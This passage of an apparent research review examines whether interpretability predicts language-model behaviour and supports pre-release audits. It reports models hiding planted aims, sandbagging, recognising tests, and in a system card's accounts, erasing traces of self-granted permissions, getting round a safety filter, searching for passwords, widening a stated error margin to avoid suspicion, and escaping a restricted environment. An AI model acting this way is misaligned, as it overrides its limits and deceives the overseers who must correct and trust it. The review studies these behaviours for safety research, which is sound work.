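Human labour is a bigger obstacle to scaling attribution graphs than computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that building a substitute for an open model with 2 billion weights would take about 210 hours on one high-end AI chip, and a larger substitute for a model with 9 billion weights about 3,800 hours. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of human work, even on prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token. At three hours per graph, explaining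 every token of a 5,000-token answer would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Anthropic (2025) has released software that lets anyone make such graphs for popular open models, so more people can share the work, but the total amount of work stays the same.

The completeness figures are not comparable. Haiku's 21.7 per cent is an error in reproducing MLP outputs, while the 20 to 40 per cent for natural language autoencoders is the variation lost from activations at one layer. Neither figure measures how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained, and the importance of the missing part could range from trivial to decisive depending on the prompt.

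For now, it makes sense to combine the methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using descriptions to generate hypotheses with little effort, then testing the important ones with more laborious methods. But researchers would have no particular reason to spend hours tracing a mechanism that never shows up in a description or a word list.

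## Whether knowledge of internals predicts behaviour on new inputs

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether looking inside a model helps people predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments bear on the argument's second premise, that understanding makes prediction possible. So far, forecasters with inside knowledge have predicted better in some conditions, but not always because they understood the model.

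### Judging answers by a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be right when the details of a task changed. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and gave it five tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Earlier researchers had proposed that language models work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then look up the name in that position.

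Huang and colleagues looked for the part of Llama's activations that holds this position by copying activations from one prompt's run into another's, as in causal abstraction. They could then use that part to check Llama's answer to any new prompt. Suppose Llama reads a sentence with names from another language and answers with the second name. The researchers copy that part of the activations into Llama's run on "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a drink to". Llama would normally answer "Alice", but it should now answer "Bob" if the copied part clearly holds "second". They repeat this with several familiar prompts, and the more often the swap has the expected effect, the more confident they are that Llama's answer to the new prompt was right.

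The outside baseline was Llama's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. The researchers also trained ordinary probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations from the end of the prompt but no account of the mechanism. As in the work of Zhou and colleagues, the scores show how often a method ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives results for five of the ten new conditions, using the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

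| New condition | Llama's confidence | Ordinary probe | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences, names from another language | 77% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Comparing prices, different currency format | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 93% | 83% | 86% |

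The mechanism check did best in eight of the ten conditions, though its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts. Probes did slightly better in the other two, the price and instruction tasks with familiar prompts. On the task with names, Llama's confidence scored 93.5 per cent on familiar names and 77 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while the mechanism check scored over 99 per cent on both. Knowledge of the mechanism also improved the probes. When the researchers trained them on the part of the activations that the mechanism uses, their score on unfamiliar names rose from 61 to 81 per cent.

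This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs, though the method only works on answers that Llama has already produced. It can flag a likely mistake but can't predict in advance what Llama will do. Checking an answer against 20 familiar prompts also takes about 20 times as much computation as producing the answer.

The new prompts also differed from the familiar ones only in details that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors or a currency symbol, so the right procedure stayed the same. The mechanism check requires someone to know the mechanism beforehand. For the multiple-choice exam, which covers 57 subjects, the researchers knew only how Llama handles the format, not how it answers questions on abstract algebra or international law. On familiar exam questions, the mechanism check scored 79 per cent and Llama's confidence scored 81 per cent.

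### Two rules that fit the same data

Huang and colleagues made predictions about one model's answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, instead asked which general rule each of 270 small transformers had learned. They trained the models, which had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or not. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one.

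| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | acceptable | acceptable | training and new tests |
| `((()` | not acceptable | not acceptable | training and new tests |
| `())(` | acceptable | not acceptable | new tests only |

Every model classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but the models disagreed on new tests with strings like the last one. Sixty-six models accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and three rejected all of them. Another 18 followed an unintended rule, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to override it only on the kinds of string they had seen.

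No test on familiar strings could reveal which rule a model would follow, so Li and colleagues looked at attention. A transformer usually has several attention heads, each of which scores the relevance of earlier tokens in its own way. At the end of a string, some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. A model needs this distinction to apply the nesting rule, but not to count. The researchers therefore predicted that a model with at least one such head, identified using only familiar strings, would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

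Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as predicted. But the method missed about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings. It couldn't identify a model that followed the nesting rule without a recognisable head.

The outside baseline used only the training settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of weight decay. Li and colleagues compared the methods on models they had held back, scoring each by how often it ranked a model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't:

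| Forecast based on | Models with familiar training settings | Models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 95% | 54% |
| Heads that track nesting | 85% | 73% |
| General attention statistics | 88% | 75% |

A forecaster who had seen other models trained with the same settings did not need to examine the model's internals. When the settings were unfamiliar, forecasts made without examining internals were little better than guessing, but the heads were still useful. This supports the idea that internal evidence matters most when past outputs are a poor guide.

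The last row of the table, however, comes from a statistical program that received 15 numbers describing each model's attention, such as its average position along the string. The program used no concept of nesting, yet its forecasts were about as good as those based on heads the researchers could interpret. So the advantage came from access to the model's internals, whether or not anyone understood them. Understanding may still have an advantage that these scores don't measure. A researcher could decide to look for heads that track nesting before seeing how any model treats the new strings, whereas the program had to learn from models whose behaviour was already known.

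The researchers repeated the test with 79 larger transformers, of about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. In the training data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

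Here, the researchers looked for a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 67 per cent of all the models, judging by the published figures. Predictions based on the head would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for always guessing "main clause".

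### Predicting a rule without carrying it out

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads helped the models apply the rule. They forced every head in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. If tracking nesting was part of how a model rejected bad strings, the model should have rejected fewer of them after this change.

This happened in models whose heads focused on the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. In models whose heads focused on the other positions in the new strings, the change made them follow the nesting rule more closely. These heads were associated with the rule across the whole set of models, but hindered it within individual models. In the transformers that formed questions, disabling the heads made almost no difference.

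The researchers conclude that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. They suggest that the obstructive heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers. A doctor can use that link even if hair colour has no effect on pain.

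This summary oversimplifies the bracket result. The researchers picked the heads for their forecasts using familiar strings but identified the obstructive heads using new strings, and a head can behave differently on the two. When they grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling those heads tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the pattern a forecaster could see in advance was usually associated with heads that supported the rule. The question-forming models are a clearer example of prediction without causation, although the prediction there was weaker.

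Correlations of this kind are also hard to establish for large language models. Li and colleagues could show that the heads were informative because they had many models whose behaviour on new inputs they could check, but the developer of a large language model has only a few comparable models. Without such checks, a readable pattern may be misleading. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer, trained to copy brackets, whose attention patterns looked meaningful but gave a false picture of how it did the task. The network could carry the information by other routes, so it did not need the attention that seemed to explain its success.

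### Forecasting what training will do

Before training a model further, developers also want to know how it will change. People can misjudge this badly, as emergent misalignment showed when training on insecure code made models malicious in other ways. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed predicting such changes with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter.

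*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a typical way to compute a persona vector. The researchers write eight instructions that call for a trait and eight that call for its opposite, pair each instruction with 15 questions, and run the model on every pair. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

To forecast the effect of a training dataset, Chen and colleagues compared each reply in it with the reply the model would have given to the same prompt before training:

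shift = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

Here a_data and a_own are the model's average activations over the two replies, and v is the persona vector, scaled to a length of 1. If a dataset's replies average 6 along the flattery direction and the model's own replies average 2, the shift is 4, so training on this dataset should make the model more flattering. A shift of zero would suggest little change.

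Chen and colleagues reported that datasets with larger shifts tended to produce models with more of the trait. This is a forecast, because researchers can calculate the shift before they train the model. For comparison, they also had a language model judge the training examples, and the persona vectors flagged some examples that this judge had missed.

The forecast does not depend on knowing how a model comes to flatter people, or how training changes its weights. Chen and colleagues could increase or reduce a trait by shifting activations along its vector, so the vector has some causal influence. But being able to influence a trait falls far short of understanding the mechanism behind it. The method also requires someone to choose the trait in advance. The dataset of 90 harmless facts that led one model to identify as Hitler would be a hard test, because no single reply in it has to look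 malicious.

A persona vector measured in English may also work less well in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares vectors for a chatbot's usual helpful character across languages. The vector differed in direction from the English one by about 23 degrees for languages with plentiful training data and about 45 degrees for languages with little. The comparison doesn't test how well the vectors predict behaviour.

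In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked for internal features connected with emergent misalignment by comparing the activity of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after harmful training. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was more active in misaligned models. Increasing its activity made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better.

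The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. They reported that with only a small share of bad data, the feature was more active even though their tests of outputs found no misalignment. But they were comparing models trained on different amounts of bad data, so the result does not show that the feature becomes active before misalignment appears during the training of a single model. A larger test of outputs might also have found rare misaligned answers. Because the researchers found the feature by studying models that had already become misaligned, it could not have helped anyone foresee the first case, though it could help a developer notice the same problem in another model.

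### Explanations that do not carry over

An explanation can pass every causal test on familiar inputs and still lead to wrong predictions about new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates English into Spanish. The English phrase "the doctor" doesn't specify gender, but its Spanish translation must be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. They might conclude that the neuron detects doctors, or that it detects men.

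The explanation that the neuron detects doctors and the explanation that it detects men both fit all the training data, and interventions on that data support both. But they make different predictions about a sentence whose doctor is clearly a woman. The model will probably use the masculine form if the neuron detects doctors, and it won't if the neuron detects men. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to think of a sentence like this one, for which the predictions differ, and test the model on it.

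Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation could become a form of evaluation, alongside benchmark scores, if it met scientific standards. Claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, meaning that they hold across repeated studies and small changes to the input. They should also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use them to find inputs that will cause a failure before anyone has seen that failure.

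They rate four common groups of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They give sparse autoencoders a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail them on reproducibility. They fail attention patterns on all three. These ratings are judgements, and the last is too harsh as a general rule, since Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make better-than-chance forecasts on held-out models.

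The paper also describes failures in real language models. Researchers used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. In other cases, researchers steered a model along a feature's direction to change its behaviour, but the same steering worked on some inputs and failed or had side effects on others.

Li and colleagues measured a similar problem in their bracket models. About a quarter of the nesting heads of the most common type focused on different positions when the strings changed. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had a large effect on new ones. The two effects were weakly related. The researchers suspect that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, someone who disables a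 part and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the part doesn't matter.

A correctly identified mechanism can still be useless for a particular forecast. Huang and colleagues found that the better they could control Llama's answer by changing part of its activations, the better that part usually predicted whether the answer was right. But some parts in early layers predicted poorly even though they gave almost complete control. This is probably because Llama easily computes the intermediate results in those parts, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. A forecaster needs to know where the process tends to go wrong as well as how it works when it succeeds.

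### A contest on mathematical reasoning

Most of these experiments used simple tasks or small models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of a public contest with harder tasks, scheduled for the second half of 2026. AIMO stands for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Entrants in the interpretability contest receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still get the right answer on most of the changed versions.

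The organisers can check these predictions because they have written, for each problem, a short program that computes the right answer when the numbers change. One problem asks for a length in a triangle, and its program computes that length for other triangles of a suitable shape. If a model solves the original but fails on most of the variants, it may have relied on a shortcut or on having seen the problem before. The organisers exclude borderline cases.

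Entrants submit a program, and their score is the percentage of cases it classifies correctly. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. An accuracy of around 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and probably more because many of the cases share a problem. Small differences in score will therefore be weak evidence that one leading entry is better than another.

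Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on signs of uncertainty in the model's written reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time. Both methods' scores varied by 7 to 10 points from one part of the data to another, so the second method may not be more accurate than the first.

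The field has lacked a shared test of forecasts on capable models with answers that entrants can't see, and the contest could provide one. But it isn't designed to show whether understanding helps. Entrants may use weights and activations, but also token probabilities and any other information from outside the model, so the winner might use no interpretability. To test the argument's second premise, the organisers would have to compare the best entry that uses internals with the best one that doesn't. They planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

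### Understanding as one aid among several

The experiments support only the mildest of the three readings of the claim that understanding is a precondition for prediction, namely that understanding is one of several things that help. Many of the successful forecasts did not require it. A forecaster who had seen similar models could use training settings alone to identify the rule that most bracket models would follow. Statistics that nobody had interpreted worked about as well as heads that made sense to people, and persona vectors gave useful warnings without an account of the mechanism.

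Knowing the mechanism was not sufficient for prediction either. Huang and colleagues had a confirmed mechanism for some tasks and could predict mistakes well but not perfectly. A better description of the same mechanism would not always have helped, because a model can change how it processes an input when conditions change. Saying that researchers who miss such a change never fully understood the model would make understanding sufficient by definition, which is of little use to someone deciding beforehand whether to trust a model.

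The distinction between understanding and access to internals also affects what kind of research deserves more effort. If unexplained internal signals are enough for most forecasts, developers could get much of the benefit from simple probes and statistics. The case for studying mechanisms would then rest on what these signals can't do, such as suggest which new inputs to test. Li and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and others, who examined the attention behind a language model's ability to count, designed an input that should mislead the model, and found that it did. A correlation usually can't suggest such an input, because it doesn't explain what the model is doing. But this single success doesn't show how often researchers fail to find such inputs, or how often ordinary testers would find them.

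Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. The existing comparisons can't settle it, because none gave outside testers the same time and money as the researchers who studied the internals. In the bracket experiment, an outside tester could have shown a model a few strings like `())(` and found out in seconds which rule it followed. Internal evidence would be more valuable for behaviour that testers can't safely or convincingly provoke, such as what a model does when it classifies a situation as unmonitored. These experiments did not test predictions of such behaviour.

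## What internal evidence adds to audits before release

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Developers usually carry one out before release, so auditors have to predict what the model will do in situations that have not arisen yet. Many of these situations would be too dangerous to stage for real, and the model may detect a simulation. Auditors also often don't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They therefore look for a general fact about the model, such as a hidden aim, that would let them predict its behaviour in many situations they cannot test.

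A model could also evade an audit by misbehaving too rarely for any test to catch it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's own report on its tests of the model, describes a check of whether the model can deliberately do something at a very low rate. Researchers asked it to use a certain variable name in its code 1 per cent of the time, so about 40 of its 4,000 answers should have contained the name. The name appeared in 18 answers when they suggested a way of making random choices, and in 2 when the prompt included a random string the model could use. It never appeared in three other versions of the test, often because the model reasoned that 1 per cent was unlikely and so the answer should be no. These results are mildly reassuring, though later models may be better at this, and the test only measures the ability if the model is trying.

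### A blind search for a hidden aim

Researchers can measure how well audits work only when they know what there is to find. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a game in which they gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams who knew nothing about the aim to investigate the model. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

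The untrained quirks make the game a good test of prediction. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate could predict more of it, but discovering the model's aim would also let her predict habits that nobody had reinforced and that she had not yet seen.

Three of the four teams found the aim, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also notes. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model, and searches of the training data. Their success can't be credited to interpretability alone, because anyone who searched the data for the right words could find documents about reward models. Developers have that data when they audit their own models, but outside auditors often don't.

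### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A game with four teams and one model provides little evidence about which tools work in general, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies flatter users, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some present faked solutions to impossible programming problems as real.

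Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. Some models only learned to imitate answers that didn't reveal it, while the training for others also penalised confessions.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations.

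The most effective tools used only the target's inputs and outputs. In one, a helper model writes many varied openings and the target continues them as plain text, without the usual chat format. This raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 per cent. Having the target write the user's next message, a technique from the 2025 game, raised it to 53.2 per cent, and forcing the target to begin its reply with chosen words raised it to 51.6 per cent. When the agent had to write the inputs for these three tools itself, without the helper model, it did no better than with conversation.

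Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five internal tools. These included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and two ways of steering the target towards honesty or confession. Whether they helped depended on how the target had been trained:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success from adding an internal tool |
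|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can make an audit worse by wasting the agent's time. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3 per cent. At other times the evidence was good but the agent failed to use it. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, sparse autoencoders revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

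On this benchmark, internal tools do not beat the best ways of prompting the model. The result might not hold for a skilled human team, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and made poor use of several tools. But training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusually readable traces, which should have favoured the internal tools. The models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing were hard for every method, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a real model with a hidden aim would resemble these models or the easier ones.

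Some evidence points in the other direction. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Auditors who could observe only the models' outputs failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model recognises an audit and behaves differently because of it, more audits of the same kind will make the auditor more confident without making her prediction more accurate. She can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

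Anthropic used a verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in words, to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested without saying so. The researchers studied audits in which another AI system played out scenarios with the model, excluding any that openly mentioned testing. They found signs of recognition in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, and in most of these the model had written nothing about being tested. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In one audit, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

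For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from employees' coding sessions and found signs of recognition in seven (0.3 per cent). The difference suggests that the verbaliser responds to something about tests. But audits contain far more dramatic events than coding sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method might raise more false alarms in real high-stakes work. The results of a probe trained to detect recognition agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's, so the 7.6 per cent is a rough estimate.

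These figures can't show whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Researchers can check by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the test again. Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained themselves, so they knew what result to expect. The model had learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised an evaluation but not in what appeared to be real use. When they subtracted an evaluation-related direction from its activations, the model wrote code as it would in real use, even though its prompt still contained the clues that it was being tested.

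Anthropic had applied a similar method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in September 2025. When researchers suppressed representations connected with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though the company judged that the model still behaved about as well as its predecessors or better. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. This is one of the clearest cases of internal access improving a forecast, because repeating the tests without it would have given the same overly favourable results. The method is still crude, because subtracting a direction to suppress a representation can disturb other parts of the computation, which may have caused some of the extra misbehaviour.

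A model may also adapt to the program that grades its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model released with different safeguards, reports that internal representations of being graded became more common during training and were less common in real use. Suppressing them changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The model's written reasoning was also denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models, which makes reading it a less dependable alternative to examining the model's internals.

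### What Anthropic found inside its 2026 models

Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internals for problems during training. Its researchers picked out features connected with ideas such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They regularly sampled records of the training and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active. Claude then sorted the flagged records into groups and removed the harmless ones, such as those in which the model was only reading a story about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

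In one flagged record, the task required deleting files, but the developers had forgotten to provide a tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The result was acceptable, but the researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Reviewers who saw only the outputs might have missed this record, because the task looked like a success. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had revealed.

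In other cases, internal evidence helped researchers interpret behaviour they could already see. An early version of the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased its own traces. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason, to keep later file comparisons tidy, but the verbaliser described the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment were active. In another session, a database search that was too broad returned an answer the model had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became active once it had seen the answer. It then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It had written down its reason for widening the margin, so a careful reader could have caught this without internal tools.

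The tools' results sometimes conflicted. When a safety filter blocked a risky setting, the model planned a way round the filter, and features for evasion and secrecy became active. But the verbaliser described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as showing that the model was getting round a check, but not that it represented this as wrong. An auditor who saw only the features might have concluded that the model was scheming.

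Labels were an even worse guide to what would happen when researchers changed a feature. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had not been given while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching, as its label suggests. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed states made destructive actions more common, apparently because it deliberated less, while steering it towards frustration made them rarer. The researchers made these useful discoveries by intervening and did not predict them from the labels.

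Researchers did not need internal tools to detect Mythos Preview's most alarming acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an early version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted its method on public websites. Researchers also struggled to explain with internal tools why some misbehaviour had increased during training. They had more success searching the training data for phrases from the misbehaviour, which in some cases led them to examples that had rewarded it.

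Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It says this was mainly because of the model's hacking skills, which it measured by giving the model hacking tasks. In a separate risk report, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Internal evidence could have affected Anthropic's earlier decision to let staff use the model widely. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before that decision, and *Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of the findings, lists interpretability among the teams involved. The model passed, and Anthropic found some of the problems with its own safety processes only after staff had begun using the model.

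The pattern was similar in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that the model internally represented these actions as breaking rules. Anthropic released the model to the public anyway, as Fable 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. In the published evidence, internal analysis has changed parts of the training and the interpretation of some incidents, but not a decision about whether to release a model. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which selected the cases it published. Many of them concern early versions of the model, and outsiders can't repeat the analyses because they don't have the weights.

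### Why Nanda doubts that interpretability can rule out deception

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda disputes an argument he used to accept, that only interpretability can reliably expose a deceptive model because its internal computations are much harder to fake than its answers. He agrees that outputs can mislead, but objects that interpretability also fails to meet the standard the argument sets for testing a model's outputs.

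Present tools reconstruct activations with errors and explain only part of what a model does. In an auditing game, researchers know which aim they planted, but in a new commercial model they can only check one imperfect measure against another. The hardest task is to show that something is absent. Finding a feature for deception and confirming it with an intervention would be evidence that a model is deceptive, but if researchers find none, the model could be honest or they could have missed the feature. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model before they could rule deception out. Models also seem to contain many small, messy rules of thumb alongside tidier mechanisms, and he guesses that deception would depend on the tidier ones.

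One reader proposed a way around the difficulty of showing that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of the model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained, without having to search it. Nobody is close to being able to try this. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that they describe. Nanda added that thousands of pieces might each make sense and still do something unexpected together.

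A better objection is that AuditBench may underestimate how much internal tools help with commercial models. Companies train these models hard to sound friendly and trustworthy, but put much less pressure on their internals. A commercial model's internals might therefore be a more reliable guide to its intentions than its outputs, by a wider margin than in research models that had only light training. This advantage would shrink if developers began rewarding models for harmless-looking activations, since training could then teach a model to hide its intentions there too. Anthropic says it never used feature activity directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview.

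Even a perfect detector of deception would miss some dangerous models. Another reader pointed out that a model might harm people while internally representing its actions as good for them, so there would be no deceptive intention to find. The workaround that the verbaliser described as legitimate is a small example of this problem.

Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title may suggest, because it concerns systems far more capable than people and a standard of something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that any existing approach will meet that standard, though he says he can't foresee what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He still wants interpretability as one layer of protection among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which use little enough computation to run all the time. But he would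 be shocked if probes could detect deception with more than 99 per cent confidence in new models and unfamiliar situations.

### Combining two imperfect checks

A check that often fails can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the other checks. Suppose outside testing misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models and an internal check misses 30. If the two fail independently, the internal check will miss 30 per cent of the 20 models that outside testing missed, so adding it cuts the number of missed models from 20 to 6.

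Now suppose that the dangerous models that pass the outside tests also tend to pass the internal check, so that it misses 16 of those 20. It also misses 14 that the outside tests catch, so it still misses 30 of the 100 overall. The internal check is as accurate as before, but it prevents far fewer mistakes, because adding it only reduces the number of dangerous models that pass from 20 to 16.

Adding an internal check also adds false alarms. If the outside tests wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, the internal check wrongly flags 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 14.5 per cent. A developer who releases a few models a year can investigate each alarm, but the same rate would produce too many to investigate in a system that monitors millions of conversations.

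Behavioural and internal evidence probably have correlated failures. In AuditBench, penalising confessions during training made the models harder to audit both by conversation and with internal tools. The two kinds of evidence may also depend on the same staged situation. Three of the internal tools in AuditBench read the model's activations on 50 general questions, so they could miss a behaviour if the questions did not activate anything related to it. And if one agent interprets both kinds of evidence, its blind spots will affect both.

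Nobody can measure this correlation in real dangerous models, but planted behaviours give some idea of it. One model was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with conversation alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 when it could question a language model about the activations. Internal evidence helped the agent find something it usually missed through conversation. But two of the outside tools, with a helper model writing the prompts, each led to the answer in 15 of the 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find that. Two versions of this model had learned secrecy by imitation, and for each of them, having the model write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 investigations.

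## What interpretability researchers are trying to achieve

Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 while suppressing its recognition of tests, without knowing in detail how the model recognised them. Some interpretability researchers now think the field should aim for results like this one, which are useful without a full explanation, while others still want to explain the whole model. The disagreement matters to anyone who supports interpretability as a way to make AI predictable, since a field that mainly builds tools may produce little of the understanding they are relying on.

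### Two standards of success

Researchers with the pragmatic aim want progress they can measure on a chosen safety problem, whatever method produces it. Researchers with the ambitious aim want a near-complete account of how a model works. Suppose a model flatters its users. A pragmatic researcher could stop after finding a change that reduces the flattery in new conversations without harming the model's other abilities. An ambitious researcher would also want to know which parts of the model produce the flattery, what activates them, and whether other parts could take over if she removed them.

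### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to pursue the ambitious aim. Its leader, Neel Nanda, now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team changed course.

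Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with large errors. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods work poorly on agents that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years.

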